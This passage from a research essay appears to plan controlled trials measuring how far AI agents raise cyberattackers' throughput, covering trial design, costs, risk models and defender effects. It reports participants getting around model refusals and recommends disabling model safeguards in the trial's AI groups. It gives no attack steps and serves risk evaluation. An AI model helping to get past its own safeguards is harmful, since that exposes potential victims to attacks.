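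If too few people agree to work without AI, a group using a chat assistant could serve as the comparison group. That may be a more realistic baseline now that more than a billion people use AI, but the trial would then measure uplift over a chat assistant instead of uplift over no AI. One expert in the interviews called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each generation of AI doubled output and every trial compared it only with the last, three trials in a row would each measure a twofold uplift while output had risen eightfold. Including even a small group without AI would help track the total uplift.

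If each person worked both with and without AI, as in METR's studies, the trial would need fewer participants. But this design is poorly suited to measuring throughput, because in the week without AI, operators could still use scripts and instructions it had written for them.

Updates to the model can also change the treatment during the trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing many more requests while the team was still designing its trial, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers should ask the provider to fix the version for the whole trial, or use a model whose files they can download and keep. If neither is possible, running all the groups at the same time at least means that any update affects both AI groups equally, though the trial would then measure the effect of a changing service.

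Safeguards also make the treatment uneven. Refusals slowed many people in RAND's trial, while 89.6% of participants in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Refusals can reduce throughput even when people get around them. If they add 20 minutes to an operation that normally takes an hour of attention, an operator can complete 30 operations in a 40-hour week instead of 40.

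The models' safeguards may also affect chat and agent requests differently, in which case a comparison between those groups would partly measure the safeguards. To measure the most that AI could add, researchers should switch the safeguards off in every AI group. An extra group with safeguards on would show how much they reduce output.

Whether participants train before or during the week changes what the trial measures. Someone who has never directed agents may spend most of the week learning how, but an attacker could practise for months. Training participants beforehand shows what practised operators can do, rather than what beginners can do in their first week, and is more useful for planning ahead. Reporting output for each day would show whether people were still improving at the end of the week.

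McCaslin and colleagues point out that training only the AI group could also teach that group something about the task. They suggest giving everyone the same AI training, including people who will not use AI. Researchers should measure experience with AI and knowledge of the subject before randomly assigning people to groups, and balance the groups on both.

### What it would cost

Three human groups of 57 would require 171 operators, working 6,840 hours in total. At the two rates METR has paid programmers, $50 and $150 an hour, participants' pay alone would cost about $342,000 or just over $1 million. Adding a chat group and an agent group that use an older model would raise this to about $570,000 or $1.7 million. Given METR's experience, paying the lower rate may not save money in the end.

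Much of the remaining cost would go into building the targets. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that organisations share libraries of tasks, which would spread the expense and make trials easier to compare. At least part of each library would have to stay private, because participants could find published tasks online and future models could learn from published solutions. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one test because a few participants had found its questions online.

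A first trial could have only two human groups, one working without AI and one supervising agents, plus repeated runs of agents alone. With 57 operators in each human group, operator pay would total between $228,000 and $684,000. This design would be enough to measure total uplift and the operator's contribution. It would also provide the first real estimates of k and the within-operator correlation, which researchers need to choose the size of a factorial trial.

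## When would more operations not mean more harm?

More operations would not mean more harm if something other than the number of attempts was already limiting attackers. An extortionist who can collect only two payments a week gains little from a third victim, yet a trial that counted accepted operations would still record an improvement. Anyone who uses throughput to measure risk therefore has to show that the number of attempts was a limiting factor.

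There is some support for the view that the number of attempts limits harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes human involvement as a bottleneck and warns that full automation could let attackers work at a much larger scale. But the most detailed estimate of how much each part of the problem matters gives the number of attempts a smaller role.

### A model with four factors

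In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each type of attack, its model multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Its efficacy uplift is the same ratio as before, but its volume uplift covers both the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

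The team applied the model to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who divert company invoices to a leading state stealing military designs. The team took the values without AI from past incidents and published data. For the values with AI, it asked what attackers could do with an AI model that solved particular problems from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

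With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Attack volume rose in most of them, with the largest increases in amateur phishing and data theft by small groups. But the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest driver of change in any scenario, even when the team assumed a future AI that could solve every benchmark task. The simulated experts' reasons included a greater risk of being caught and a lack of the infrastructure needed for more attacks. These findings are compatible because volume also rises when AI brings in new attackers.

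"Never the largest" is a weaker result than it sounds. To divide up the change, SaferAI took the logarithm of each factor's gain as a share of the total, which works like this in an invented case:

| Factor | AI multiplies it by | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.5 | 18% |
| Attempts per attacker | 2 | 32% |
| Chance of success | 3 | 50% |
| Damage per success | 1 | 0% |

Harm rises ninefold here. The extra attempts are only the second-largest contributor, but without them harm would rise 4.5-fold, so a trial that didn't count them would miss half of the resulting harm.

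The ranking also depends on estimates of quantities, which the language model was worst at. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare simulated experts with human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attempts, were often lower, by as much as 70%. If the simulated experts had reported a doubling of the attempts in the table when attempts had really quadrupled, correcting that figure would make attempts the largest driver, with 48% of the change. The same bias could affect the number of attackers and the damage per success, so correcting all three estimates would not necessarily put attempts first.

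Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found it promising that simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with human experts'. That is a reason to keep developing the method, but correlation can't detect consistent underestimation, because estimates that were all exactly 70% too low would still correlate perfectly with the right answers.

The model is also older than the agentic attacks of 2026. Its "state of the art" was an AI that solved 55% of the problems it tried on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93% by early 2026. Age can't be the whole explanation, since the number of attempts did not come first even when the AI was assumed to be much stronger. A bigger problem may be that both benchmarks score one challenge at a time.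 The experts, human and simulated, had to guess from success on single tasks how many more attacks a person would launch in a year, whereas a throughput trial would measure that increase.

The human experts disagreed about that guess. Some expected many more attempts, because technical work takes most of an attacker's time and AI could do much of it. Others doubted that criminal groups would want to attract so much attention. The hacktivist who pursued 42 targets in a month evidently accepted that attention, though investigators are most likely to find attackers who take such risks. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its figures and prefers controlled trials where feasible.

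The model does not show that attempts are unimportant, but more attempts do not always mean more harm. Because the model multiplies four separate factors, it leaves out ways in which raising one can lower another. More attempts may alert defenders, repeat the same mistake, exceed the attacker's capacity to collect money, or use up the easiest targets.

### Defenders who notice

Attackers who run many operations at once give defenders more to notice. Otto reports that the tools in Google's fully automated case left noisy traces. A single operation can also be noisy. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, reports that AI agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 through thousands of separate actions.

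Noise helps defenders only if someone acts on it. According to *BlueSTAR*, software raises the alerts in most defences and can carry out a response, but human analysts still decide which alerts are real and how to respond. If analysts can examine 100 alerts a day and automated attacks raise the number of alerts from 100 to 400, three quarters go unexamined. More attacks could then make each one more likely to succeed, at least until defenders automate those decisions too.

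Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for security exercises, first with no defence and then against defending agents that could strengthen the network, watch for intrusions and respond. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the most effective defence cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. On a simulated company network built for professional exercises, the attacker took three times as long and got into 45% fewer machines.

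Those results are encouraging for defenders, but they don't isolate the effect of detecting an attack, because the defending agents also fixed weaknesses. One setup gave a single agent full control over every machine, which is more than many companies would allow. Quick detection was not always enough. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, then made serious mistakes, including locking itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as when there was no defence.

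Most tests of attackers leave all this out, which is why Sperisen and colleagues at RAND called for tests to include active defenders. The cyber ranges in AISI's trends report also lack active defenders, and they don't penalize attackers for setting off alerts.

Human defenders would be impractical in a trial with 100 targets per operator, but AI defenders might be practical. In some of the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a small model that an organisation could run on its own computers defended as well as Opus 4.6. Researchers could put the same defending agent on every target and count an operation as accepted only if it reached its goal before the defender stopped it. They could also measure, as *Synthetic APTs* (2026) did, the time between an attacking agent's first observable action and the first sign that the defender had detected it.

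The defenders would need their own score, because a defender that shuts down the network at every alert would stop all attacks and most of the company's work. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) measured both attack losses and defence costs over 134 simulated attacks. The automated defender that best limited attack losses also had the highest defence costs. A version that chose to wait more often, 94% of the time, had the best overall score even though it sometimes let the attacker in. Human operators were best at avoiding false alarms.

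For throughput, it matters most whether targets warn one another. Take the earlier operator who makes 40 attempts a week with agents, eight a day, and succeeds in 30% of them. Suppose that by Tuesday evening one target has recognised the attack and told the rest, and that the chance of success then falls to 5%. The operator can expect 4.8 successes from the first 16 attempts and 1.2 from the other 24, for a total of six instead of the 12 expected if the targets were isolated. That is still four times the 1.5 expected without AI, if slower attacks by hand attract no warning. A trial could measure the effect of warnings by letting defenders share them in a random half of the target pools.

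The results would soon go out of date, though perhaps less quickly than those of tests with passive targets. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that tests with active defenders will stay difficult because attackers and defenders can draw on the same advances in AI. That will be true of the real world only if defenders adopt new AI models as quickly as attackers do. SaferAI expects attackers to be faster, so it left new defences out of its model.

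### Copies that fail together

If 40 copies of one agent attack 40 targets with the same instructions, they may all make the same mistake, whereas 40 people would make different ones.

Shared failure does not change the average number of successes. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, 40 attempts a week produce 12 successes on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 40 fail is less than one in a million. If they all succeed or fail together, the operator gets 40 successes in 30% of weeks and none in the other 70%. Shared failure therefore matters most when one success would be enough, because extra attempts add little to the chance of getting one if they tend to fail together.

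Defenders also have an advantage when every copy of an operation depends on the same flaw, because one repair stops them all. The operator then has to repeat the setup work. An average taken over a single week can miss this advantage.

An overall success rate does not show how often attempts fail on the same tasks. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. That could mean that it succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task, or in every attempt at four out of five tasks.

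Researchers can tell these cases apart by running the same agent on each target several times. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts on each of 100 targets and succeeds in 30% of the attempts. If the failures are bad luck, it should get into about 97 of the targets. If they are built into the way the agent works, it will get into only 30. These runs need no human participants, so they could be part of the agents-alone group.

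A trial with people could then test how well operators recover. Midway through the week, researchers would fix one common weakness in a random half of the remaining targets. They would record how far output fell and how much attention each operator spent getting the agents working again. Giving some operators several models to choose from would show whether that choice protects a campaign against such fixes.

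### Work that only a person can do

An attacker who wants money has to collect it, and that step has historically been hard to expand. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews research on the economics of cybercrime, including a study that traced spam from the first message to the final sale. The study found that a few banks handled the vast majority of the payments and were far harder to replace than websites or servers. Attackers can easily add accounts, traffic and infrastructure, but ways of getting paid are scarce and subject to identity checks.

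If the operator in the example can collect only four payments a week, 12 successes bring in four payments. AI would then multiply successes by eight but payments by only about 2.7. Some obstacles are also social. According to SaferAI's human experts, the hardest part of entering the ransomware business is getting an established group to accept you, and one such group asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

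Discussions among cybercriminals suggest that limits like these have slowed the use of AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (March 2026) found almost no talk of using coding assistants or agents to expand most existing kinds of crime, including ransomware. The exceptions were activities that already relied on bots, such as romance scams, where people used AI to hide the signs of automation. Automated tools looked easy to set up but became complicated to manage in large numbers, and profits per victim fell. The study predates several of the campaigns described earlier. Successful attackers may also have little reason to discuss their methods, so the study is better evidence about typical criminals than about the most capable ones.

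AI could also loosen the limit. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) starts from a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing the attack

Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $20 per victim. It needs 2,500 victims to break even, which pushes criminals towards generic demands they can send to everyone. Tailoring the demand to each victim used to take too much human effort. If AI did that work and raised earnings to $100 per victim, the attack would break even with 500 victims. In SaferAI's terms, AI would have increased the damage per success, and an attacker could do more total harm with fewer operations.

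The attacker's income is also a poor measure of harm. A company that refuses to pay a ransom still has to restore its systems, so SaferAI estimates ransom and recovery costs separately. Spies and hacktivists may not need a payment. For them, the manual step might be reading what they have stolen, which AI can speed up.

To measure how much the manual work matters, a trial could follow each accepted operation with a harmless task that only a person can complete, such as a call with an actor playing an official. Only a random half of the operators would have to do it. Comparing the two halves would show how much throughput falls when operators have to complete a manual task after each success. Researchers should report the target's simulated loss separately from the operator's simulated earnings, because a backlog of uncollected payments reduces the earnings but may not reduce the loss.

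### Running out of weak targets

Attackers usually prefer easy targets, so each additional attempt is likely to be less productive than the last. Suppose the 40 best targets available to the operator look like this:

| Targets, easiest first | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50% | 5 |
| 11–20 | 30% | 3 |
| 21–40 | 10% | 2 |

Without AI, the operator makes five attempts, all on the easiest targets, and can expect 2.5 successes. With agents, the operator tries all 40 targets and can expect ten. Volume uplift is eightfold, but expected successes rise only fourfold.

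In this example, AI does not change the chance of success against any particular target, but the average success rate falls from 50% to 25%. A researcher calculating efficacy uplift from those averages could wrongly conclude that AI had made each attempt half as effective. Researchers could avoid this mistake by comparing the two groups on the same targets, or by giving some operators their targets in a random order. They should also report the success rate for the first five attempts, the next five and so on, to show how much one more attempt adds.

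Competition between attackers tightens the limit. If ten operators share those 40 targets and avoid duplicating each other's work, they have time for 50 attempts a week even without AI, which is enough to try every target once. Agents would let them finish sooner, but the first round of attempts would produce the same ten successes. Adding up the results of ten separate trials, each with its own copy of the pool, would give a prediction of 100. One of the tools in Google's November case removed other attackers' access to the same systems, which suggests that such crowding happens in practice.

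The supply of weak targets can grow, however. Otto reports that Google counted 22 *zero-days* in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's makers know about them. The counts include flaws that people found without AI, and better detection might explain some of the increase. But a new flaw in popular software can suddenly make thousands of well-defended organisations easy targets, and an operator with spare capacity can attack more of them before they fix it.

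A trial could include both effects. In one condition, several operators would share a single pool of targets, and researchers would measure the group's total. The group would be the unit of analysis, so this condition would need many more participants and might be practical only as a small supplement. In another condition, researchers would add a batch of newly weakened targets on Wednesday, repair them on Friday, and count how many each operator reached in time. If operators with agents did better mainly during those two days, the gain would come from speed in an emergency, which a weekly total would understate.

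### Where one success is enough

Fraud and many kinds of intrusion are easy to repeat, because an attacker loses little from a failed message or login and can reuse the same preparation for the next attempt. Each success adds to the harm. The four limits reduce the gain from higher volume in these fields, but in the examples above a lone operator still achieves roughly three or four times as many successes or payments as before. A trial of single-task success would show no change.

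Every attempt in laboratory biology takes materials, equipment and hours at a bench. Few participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core tasks, even with eight weeks to try. If bench work takes 90% of the time for each attempt, an AI that did everything else instantly would let a person make only 11% more attempts.

When a single success could be catastrophic, the quantity to worry about is the chance of at least one:

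chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt) ^ attempts

With a 5% chance of success per attempt and time for ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40%. An eleventh attempt raises it to 43%, while doubling the chance per attempt raises it to 65%. AI advice that makes a person better at the work therefore matters far more than the time AI saves, and whether a novice can complete the task at all remains the better main outcome. Researchers should still record the length and number of attempts, because the balance would shift if operators could hand the bench work to machines.

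Some cyberattacks are like biology in this respect. A *worm* is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey that asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite-level exploits. With that ability widely available, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

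The survey was small and asked about a hypothetical, so the figures are rough. But they show why the outcome a trial measures should depend on how the harm grows, not simply on whether the field is biology or cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, for example, an operator who released one successful worm might never need to start a second operation.
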